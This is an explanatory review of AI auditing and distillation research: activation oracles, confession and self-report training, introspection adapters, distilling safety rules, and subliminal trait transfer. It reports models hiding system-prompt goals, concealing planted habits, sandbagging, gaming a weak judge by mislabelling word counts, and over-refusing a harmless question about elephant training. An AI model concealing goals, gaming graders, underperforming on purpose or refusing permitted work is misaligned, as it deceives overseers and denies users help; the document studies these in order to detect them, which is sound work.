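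They argue that some of the earlier failures came from poor measurement. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like chance. But the probability they give to "Yes" still rises when "Yes" is correct. On one test for swayed answers, the original oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.83. Poor measurement cannot be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC and found much lower values, though with a different test.

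An auditor can filter out some wrong answers by asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were right. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the answers were right in 94.3% of them. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right ones.

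An oracle's stated confidence is unreliable. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Over twenty attempts, the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. Having the oracle score a list of 20 possible words worked best and more than doubled accuracy in one case.

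An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such list, however, and repetition cannot expose a mistake that an oracle makes every time. An oracle can also miss something entirely, so a report of nothing suspicious does not show that there was nothing to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words.

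### Learning to admit wrong answers

Researchers can instead train a model to report on itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level factual questions, each of which appeared twice. In one copy, the model answered correctly and then confirmed this when asked whether it had been truthful. In the other, it answered incorrectly and then admitted it. The training covered both steps, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

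The researchers then gave the model a hidden goal in its system prompt, such as sending a suspicious link to someone it was tutoring, and told it to keep the goal secret. Afterwards, they asked whether it had hidden goals and scored its answers by F1, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, so its F1 was 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the goal.

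Training on only 770 short examples produced this result, and two follow-up experiments help explain it. In one, Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit wrong answers that they had written for it, and most of the benefit disappeared. The model seems to need practice admitting mistakes it would make itself.

The other experiment used hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call that answer false taught it little about honesty. Training it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the benefit. The labels were therefore useful when they matched what the model believed rather than what was true. This is a problem for tasks that people cannot judge, because a labeller may not know the right answer or what the model believes.

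The test has a weakness because the goal was written in the prompt. The model only had to repeat what it had read, and it might be unable to describe a goal acquired in training. Admitting the goal also meant disobeying the system prompt, and the fine-tuning had made the model less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause of the admissions, but they recommend tests in which honesty does not require disobedience.

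### A separate reward for confessing

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty and completeness. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the main answer, so the model can earn one reward for cheating and another for admitting it.

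A model that judges confessions can be fooled into rewarding a false one, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader earns more reward on average. But if a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, an honest confession earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession should be easy to accept, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated.

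An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge's verdicts on its answers became less accurate. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model came to admit these failures nearly 100% of the time.

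Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it does not show what share of violations the model failed to confess. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

The judge doesn't need correct answers, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training on any task. But without correct answers, the judge can only reward confessions that look honest. Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession may cover only what people thought to ask about.

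### Reporting habits that researchers planted

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe habits they had picked up in fine-tuning. The researchers made nearly 700 copies of a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned each to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that works on all the copies. When a copy with the adapter is asked about unusual behaviour, it should describe its own habit in the first person. The researchers trained the adapter further with direct preference optimisation, using pairs of reports to favour accurate ones over invented ones.

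They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right for 59% of the models when the investigator could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that examined the model's internals.

The adapter also worked on a model that researchers had trained to exploit 52 known biases in a reward model. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the resulting behaviours, compared with 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported their shared purpose of earning a high reward.

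False alarms are the main problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the base model, many of its reports described habits from the training set that it did not have. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperform reported doing so in 33.0% of answers, but AuditBench models that do not deliberately underperform also reported it in 15.8%. A single report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming, which should raise an auditor's initial estimate of 1% to only about 2%.

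The adapter is also less sensitive to habits that the base model already had before the adapter's training. For two habits, it gave correct reports 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added the habit after training the adapter, but 8% and 10% of the time when the habit was already there. A developer would also want to know about faults in the original model, which has no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

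### Whether training does better than asking

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both activation oracles and introspection adapters, asked whether confession training does any better than simply telling an untrained model to confess. The same question applies to all three kinds of self-report:

| Method | Training signal | Asking without training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
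| Self-report fine-tuning | Known right and wrong answers | F1 of 0 | F1 of 0.98 |
| Confessions | A judge's score for honesty | Already fairly good | More explicit |
| Introspection adapters | Descriptions of planted habits | 2 of 52 behaviours | 16 of 52 behaviours |

The case for training is weakest for confessions. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, and the OpenAI team found no deliberate omissions when they examined its failures, so there was apparently little dishonesty for training to remove. Barak and colleagues found that the trained model was more likely to state plainly that bad behaviour had broken an instruction, where it might previously have expressed uncertainty. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model seemed to do worse, mostly in borderline cases where it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why. Marks guessed that training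 had made confessions more thorough rather than more honest. A better test would use a model that already lies in its confessions before training.

For the other two methods, training clearly works better than asking the model directly, but clever prompting narrows the gap. Li and colleagues got every detail of the hidden goals out of an untrained Claude Sonnet 4 by starting its reply for it. When they also gave the model an innocent cover story, the share of details recovered fell by 40 to 48 percentage points on three of the four tasks. On AuditBench, the adapter beat the next-best tool by only six points.

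### Telling reading from guessing

A right answer about a planted secret shows that a method can work, but the model might have guessed it. To check, researchers can ask the same question of an oracle given no activations and of an ordinary model that sees only the text. If these do as well as the oracle with activations, the activations have added nothing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the critique by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends making the test without activations standard and using tasks that text inversion cannot solve.

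It is harder to rule out that the oracle is reporting its own conclusions instead of the target model's. In an example from Anthropic, a target model might have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. A capable oracle could correctly infer this from the same clues, then wrongly report it as the target's belief.

Swapping activations gives stronger evidence. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) took pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer than the original in some respect and one riskier. They asked both models the same question about how their safety had changed, then replaced parts of one model's activations with the other's. The altered model's answer shifted towards the other model's answer. Both models had read the same text, so the difference must have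 come from inside the models. However, the researchers used only pairs in which both models had answered correctly, so the experiment shows where correct answers come from but doesn't measure how common they are.

The same study tested whether the skill carries over to changes that nobody planted. Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. They used 1,523 harmful requests to measure whether each model had become safer or riskier than its original, and trained adapters to report the change. The figures show how often the reports gave the right direction (safer, riskier or unchanged) for new models and new kinds of harm:

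| Original model | Always guessing the commonest answer | Standard adapter | Improved adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The improved adapter processes the original model's activations separately from the changes made by fine-tuning. It did moderately better than guessing on one model and hardly better on the other. The standard adapter, which resembles the one Shenoy and colleagues used, did worse than guessing on both. This is the closest test so far of the hope behind all these methods, and the result is weak. The test also covered only changes the researchers could measure, because they could not have marked the answers otherwise.

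Even when nobody knows the right answer, an auditor can test a report by checking what it predicts. If an oracle reports that a model fakes its results whenever a programming task is impossible, the auditor can give the model an impossible task and check whether it does. This works for habits, which recur, but not for a plan that the model would carry out only once, or only when it was sure that nobody was testing it.

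## Distilling written rules and reasoning into a model's weights

Reports about hidden habits are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what training taught the model. When developers write down the rules a model should follow, they at least know what they meant to teach. The simplest way to apply the rules is to put them in the prompt, since a model usually follows them better when they are there. Developers can then use the model with the rules in its prompt as a teacher, and train the model without them to answer in the same way. Nobody has to write or grade the answers, because the training signal comes from how the teacher applies the rules.

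### From example conversations to written principles

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this method context distillation. They wanted to turn models trained only to predict text into helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt contained no rules, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

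A prompt this long takes up space and computation every time the model runs. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it doesn't have the same effect as putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model predicts 64 next if the list is in its prompt, but fine-tuning on the list doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text, only continue the pattern once someone starts counting.

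Context distillation preserves the effect of the prompt by minimising

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is a piece of text and p is the model in training. The researchers ran their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, with the prompt on ordinary training text and on questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. For each token, they stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest continuations and treated all the others as a 51st option. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities without the prompt.

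On many tests the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, and they reduced toxic language by a similar amount. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. Askell and colleagues were more concerned about what the prompt could teach the model. For example, a model that imitates an honest assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

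*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used a short list of written principles in place of example conversations. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmful answers, and without the evasive replies that earlier assistants gave. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use it for reinforcement learning, much as in InstructGPT. When developers change the principles, they can generate new comparisons without hiring people to label more answers.

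*Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied a similar idea to OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. Constitutional AI uses its principles to guide how training data is produced. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the text of the safety rules and trains it to work out which ones apply to a request. First, a model with the relevant rules in its prompt writes its reasoning and an answer, and the model in training learns to produce both without being shown the rules. This is context distillation applied to reasoning. Then, as the course provider BlueDot explains, a judge model scores further answers against the rules, and these scores become the reward for reinforcement learning.

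This design helps oversight because a person can read the model's reasoning and see which rule it cited. But the reasoning may omit what influenced the answer, as in the Word Chain experiment, where chains of thought almost never revealed the exploit. The judge is also a model, so if it misreads a rule, training rewards the same misreading.

### How on-policy distillation works

Askell and colleagues trained their student model on text it had not written. This off-policy training has the same weakness as behavioural cloning. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) trace the on-policy alternative back to DAgger.

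In the version that uses a rulebook, the student reads a question x without the rules and writes a complete answer. The teacher, often a copy of the same model, reads the rules C, the question and the student's answer so far. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Let hₜ be the question and everything the student has written before position t. Training minimises the average, over many questions and the student's own answers to them, of

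Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ T(· | C, hₜ) )

where π is the student and T is the teacher. The student's probabilities come first, an ordering that researchers call reverse KL.

Suppose someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's locked house, and only three words could begin the answer. Each word contributes the student's probability for it times ln(student / teacher), so the calculation for the first word is:

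| Word | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher / student) | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 70% | 10% | −1.95 | 1.36 |
| "Sorry" | 20% | 60% | 1.10 | −0.22 |
| "Why" | 10% | 30% | 1.10 | −0.11 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1.03 |

Nearly all the pressure comes from "Sure", which has a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher. If the terms were weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead (forward KL), the total would be 0.79, and the largest contribution would come from "Sorry", which has a high probability under the teacher.

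Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so many systems score only the word the student wrote. The signal is then the logarithm in the fourth column. It is −1.95 for "Sure", so training makes that word less likely when the student writes it, and 1.10 for "Sorry", which training makes more likely. The signal's average over the student's choices is −1.03, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed.

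Song and Zheng describe a weakness in the version that needs less computation. A negative signal lowers the score of the word the student chose and raises the scores of the others in proportion to the student's current probabilities, regardless of which word the teacher prefers. If the student gave "Why" 29.9% and "Sorry" 0.1%, marking down "Sure" would raise the score of "Why" about 300 times as much as that of "Sorry". The student would rarely choose "Sorry", so it would be slow to learn that the teacher prefers it.

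If the student writes "Sure", the teacher predicts the next word from there and may give "but" a higher probability than "first", so the student can learn to recover from a bad start. In off-policy training, the teacher might write "Sorry, I can't help with that", and the student would learn to reproduce that sentence but get no practice at continuing after "Sure".

The source of the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices, so a method can use the student's text with forward KL. Song and Zheng add that answers from an earlier version of the student are also off-policy, even if the teacher rescores them, because the current student might no longer produce them.

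Several developers now use on-policy distillation. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the technical reports for Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all from Chinese companies, describe it as part of the training that follows text prediction. Song and Zheng also discuss DeepSeek-V4 when they consider the resources needed for teachers to score so much text. Developers use the method to transfer many kinds of ability, so they may not all be using it to teach written rules.

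### Models that teach themselves a safety policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to teach models a written safety policy. The method is designed for cases where a regulator or company publishes new rules before anyone has collected examples of good answers. It needs only the policy and a strong language model, which writes a varied set of requests that would violate the policy.

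Many of these requests are useless for training because the model already refuses them, or because they make little sense. To find the useful ones, the researchers generate one answer with the policy in the prompt and one without it. They then calculate

s = (student's average log-probability for its own answer) − (student's average log-probability for the teacher's answer)

The averages are per token, so long answers have no built-in disadvantage. A high score means the student is likely to give its usual answer and unlikely to give the one the policy calls for. Training uses only the highest-scoring requests.

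The teacher and student start as the same model. After each training step, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as the student improves. Wu and colleagues use reverse KL because they care more about stopping the student from breaking the policy than about teaching it every acceptable answer. To save computation, they compare only the student's 256 most probable tokens at each position.

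They tested three models on harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. They also used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the averages, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest questions answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
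| Original model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on model-written safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The trained model resisted attacks much better than the original model did when given the policy. A student that only copied a fixed teacher would not be expected to surpass it. The moving teacher may partly explain the improvement, since it combined the policy with whatever the student had already learned. Using the highest-scoring requests instead of random ones also raised the share of attacks the model resisted in one set of jailbreaks, from 74% to 88%.

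The results were similar for policies on law, finance and medicine. In finance, the average harmfulness of the model's answers to unsafe requests fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its accuracy on financial questions stayed at 42%, whereas fine-tuning on safe answers reduced it to 35%. But other models scored the answers in all the safety tests, and the tests covered only single text requests. Wu and colleagues also assumed a clear policy, whereas real policies can be long, ambiguous or inconsistent.

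### Safe answers that explain less

PolicyAlign's tests measured whether the model answered harmless questions, but not how much it explained. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a serious loss of explanation in models that read both images and text. The teacher saw a set of safety principles that the student did not, and training minimised reverse KL on the student's own answers.

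A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model became much safer after training, with its score on one test of hidden hazards rising from 69% to over 99%. But judges rated its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Its answers had become shorter and more alike. Asked about the techniques used to train circus elephants, the original model described them and explained why experts consider them abusive. The trained model began by refusing to help, called the training cruel and offered to talk about elephant welfare instead.

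The problem here began with the teacher, which became brief and cautious when given the principles. Reverse KL made this worse because it penalized the student for careful explanations, which the teacher was now unlikely to write. In reasoning tasks, this kind of training can also fail because the student picks up clues to an answer that only the teacher has seen, but that was not the cause here, since the trained model's answers shared very few words with the principles. Adding some forward KL kept the answers more helpful but removed most of the safety gains.

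Wen and colleagues explain the loss with a simplified geometric model. It treats risk and expressiveness as two directions in which an answer can vary, with ρ measuring how closely they are linked. If a safety rule pushes against risk with force g, the resulting changes are

change in risk = −g / (1 − ρ²)

change in expressiveness = ρg / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is zero, expressiveness does not change. If ρ is −0.5, risk falls by 1.33g and expressiveness by 0.67g, so the answer loses half a unit of expressiveness for each unit of risk removed. The conclusion assumes that ρ is negative, but the model helps explain why a rule that only marks what to avoid can still change answers that were already acceptable.

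To fix this, the researchers trained the teacher before using it. Some training examples included the principles in the prompt but kept the answer the original model had given without them. In others, stronger models wrote safe answers, and the original model rewrote them in its own style. The researchers selected among these rewrites to match the lengths of the original model's answers. The teacher could then learn to answer with the principles in its prompt without becoming curt.

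With this teacher, the student won 78% of safety comparisons with the original model, and 81% of helpfulness comparisons on the test where helpfulness had previously fallen to 25%. Its score on visual mathematics problems fell only from 74.8% to 72.7%. But compared with the untrained teacher's student, it was safer on three of the six safety tests and less safe on the other three. On one of these, it scored 81%, while the curt model scored 92%. Training the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two cut the student's win rate for safety from 78% to 56%.

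### When the teacher joins in too late

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the teacher could still make a harmful answer safe after the student had begun writing it. The student wrote the first t tokens, the teacher continued with safety instructions in its prompt, and the researchers checked whether the completed answer was safe. The share of safe answers dropped steeply as t increased. Once the student has written several paragraphs of a harmful answer, the teacher's probabilities often favor continuing it, so a student trained on them may learn to continue harmful answers.

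Stopping every answer early would avoid this, but longer openings also have a benefit. When the researchers had the student continue from a safe opening written by the teacher, the student was more likely to stay safe if the opening was longer. They therefore set the limit on the student's answers at the greatest length from which the teacher could still rescue at least 75% of them. In one run, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 training steps, by which time the student was making fewer bad starts.

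The other fault they found was that much of the training signal concerned style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence between student and teacher. Most of these were unrelated to safety, such as punctuation, common words like "the", and words that both models preferred but with different confidence. In the smallest model tested, training on only one of these kinds of token still raised the share of safe answers from 54% to between 76% and 79%, but the gain per token was less than half that from safety-related words.

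EOPSA trains only on tokens that appear to matter for safety. These include turns from compliance to refusal (where the student would write "The" and the teacher "But"), moves towards checking a request ("make" becomes "check") and words about risk, such as "illegal". Before training, another language model compiles a list of such words for each family of models. Unlike the other two methods, EOPSA uses forward KL. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the results were:

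| Training | Safe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning score (%) | Tokens trained on per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | – |
| All tokens | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 654 |
| Adjusted length only | 86.1 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 473 |
| Selected tokens only | 89.2 | 7.4 | 61.2 | 9 |
| Both | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 7 |

Choosing which tokens to train on helped more than adjusting the length. Training only on words that signalled a shift to checking the request raised safety to 89%, using an average of less than one token per answer. The model could presumably already identify dangerous requests and needed to learn when to stop and consider them. That would make refusal unusually easy to distil. Other rules, such as giving balanced advice, may have no telltale words to select.

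EOPSA also had a drawback for another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It raised the model's safety score to 96%, compared with 76% for training on all tokens, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 15%.

Teachers can also mislead students outside safety training. Gan and colleagues studied mathematics and programming, where software can check the final answer. They averaged the teacher's signal over each complete answer to see whether training would make that answer more or less likely. The teacher often favoured wrong answers that used familiar steps or disfavoured correct ones that used unusual methods. Discarding both kinds of answer raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student on seven mathematics tests from 40.7% to 45.9%. But this filter only works when the correct answers can be identified, so it can't be used on tasks that nobody can mark.

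### Turning reasoning into direct answers

Developers can also distil slow reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, borrowed the psychological terms for fast, automatic thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2). They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions by various slow methods, then trained it to give the final answers immediately. For each question, they sampled several answers and trained on the most common one, without using known correct answers.

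One slow method has the model rephrase a question before answering it. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two simple puzzles:

| Puzzle | Direct answer | Rephrase, then answer | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of some words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Track whether a coin is still heads up | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |

The coin puzzle is the more typical case, as the distilled model kept nearly all the benefit of rephrasing with much less computation. On the letter puzzle, the student far outperformed its teacher, but rephrasing accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers trained the model on its own most common direct answers, without any rephrasing, accuracy rose to 69.5%, so practice at one narrow task explains much of the gain. Selecting the most common answer also helped, since training without this step gave 87.5%.

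Another slow method reduces flattery by having the model first rewrite a question to remove irrelevant material, such as the user's own opinion, and then answer the rewritten version. After distillation, the model resisted biased questions about as well without rewriting them first.

A third method makes a model a better judge of other models' answers, which is directly relevant to supervision. The model lists criteria suited to the question, scores an answer on each separately and averages the scores. This takes five to six times as much computation as asking for a verdict. To distill the method, Yu and colleagues started with about 20,000 pairs of answers and removed those where the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The distilled judge wrote only four tokens, yet agreed with people more often than the original method did. It agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did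 on one of the two test sets, and slightly less often on the other.

Distillation failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved more of them when it reasoned step by step, but training it on the answers alone worked poorly. Only 57% of those answers were correct, which probably hurt the results. Yu and colleagues thought the main difficulty was that mathematics requires a different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. A model can learn to ignore an irrelevant opinion in one step, but it may not be able to do several dependent calculations before it starts writing its answer.

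Models trained extensively in reasoning may be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that such models can solve hard problems while writing little more than a direct answer. Ordinary language models do badly when they must rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating another model's. The Cogito models also suggest that training can shorten reasoning considerably without removing it.

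Even when distillation preserves accuracy, an overseer loses the intermediate text. A person reading the slow judge's scores might notice that it gave too much credit for length or left out an important criterion, but the distilled judge gives only a verdict. Distilling the rephrasing step also removes useful evidence, because the rewritten question can reveal that the model misunderstood what the user wanted. Deliberative alignment puts the rules into the weights but keeps the reasoning about them visible, which makes answers longer.

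A developer who distils a slow method into a quick model can still run the slow method on a sample of questions and look for cases where the two give different answers. This comparison misses errors that both make, but a person might find those in the slow method's reasoning.

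## What a student picks up from its teacher unasked

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire its teacher's preferences from text that has nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. A distilled student can therefore learn more than the contents of its training text, which developers choose and expect it to learn.

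### A love of wolves, passed on in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original design with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

1. They told a teacher, in its system prompt, that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
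4. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies without the teacher's system prompt.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, the model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate reached at most 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt. It reached 97.9% when the prompt in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT.

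Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on numbers changes a model's preferences regardless of which teacher wrote them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, they trained another student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. That student's internal activity barely shifted towards the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also found that shuffling the numbers within the replies destroyed the signal.

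The order of the numbers matters less in some models than in others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo.

Code and written reasoning can also carry traits, including harmful ones. Hughes (2026) reported in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models had picked up violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence.

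### Why one step moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains it, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

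A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

δ = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

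δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's change affects the output.

Suppose the trait left two of the teacher's weights higher than the student's, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.1. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the two models' outputs differ by 0.5. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, raises the student's weights by 0.05 and 0.10. The student's distance from the teacher's weights falls from about 0.32 to 0.25, although it has trained on only a single output, which was unrelated to the trait.

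If the teacher and student had started with different weights, their outputs would differ for many reasons besides the trait. The same weight might also have a different function in each model, so a student that learned to copy the teacher's outputs would not necessarily acquire the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an especially clean demonstration, in which researchers train a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and give it a few extra outputs that have no task. They then train a student with the same starting weights to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, ran this test with six extra outputs, and their student became nearly as good as its teacher at recognising digits without training on any images of them.

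The theorem covers only one training step and does not guarantee a large effect. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that in the digit experiment, the pull towards the trait stayed weak but positive throughout training and helped cause the transfer.

Zhang and Chen also ran a harder test, in which the teacher had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals and the student copied only the teacher's ordinary answers about digits. Two students built as convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. A small, simpler network made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. In the formula's terms, the part of Δ that carries a trait may hardly affect the outputs the student copies.

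### How much the starting model matters

Tang and colleagues tested whether a student must share its teacher's starting point to pick up its bias. They used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which has several versions trained from different random weights or on the same text in a different order. For each teacher-student pair, they tried many training settings and compared the students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

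| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared start, but it is usually far weaker without one. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points when both the initial weights and the text order differed.

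Transfer between models is easier when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In a method called phantom transfer, a teacher that loves the United Kingdom, for example, answers everyday requests, and a judge that knows about the preference removes any answer that hints at it. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and models could often identify by reading it. In such cases, any model can learn from the traces that the filter missed.

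On-policy distillation also transmits preferences. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary documents and screened the text for the teacher's favourite animal. The students still acquired the preference, because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even where the student had not used them. When the researchers excluded from the scoring 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, the effect shrank sharply but did not disappear.

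### What the student seems to learn

Blank and colleagues give the most developed explanation of how numbers can transmit a preference. They averaged the teacher's activations with and without the animal prompt and took the difference, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to an ordinary model's activations makes it behave much as if it had the prompt. The vector also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference.

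Several experiments support this. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the numbers it wrote no longer passed on the trait. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that could not change the model's stated preference (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and preferences for those four did not transfer. But undoing the change along the student's own vector removed only a little more than half of the behaviour, so the vector is not the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues also found that, in their models, the vector's strength no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

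A model can pick up a preference from number data even without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed their favourite animals by skipping certain numbers during training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random seeds, so a single list of suspicious numbers probably wouldn't work for every student.

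### When the effect appears and disappears

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and it was strongest for LoRA adapters of intermediate rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each block of weights. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1, though Blank and colleagues found some.

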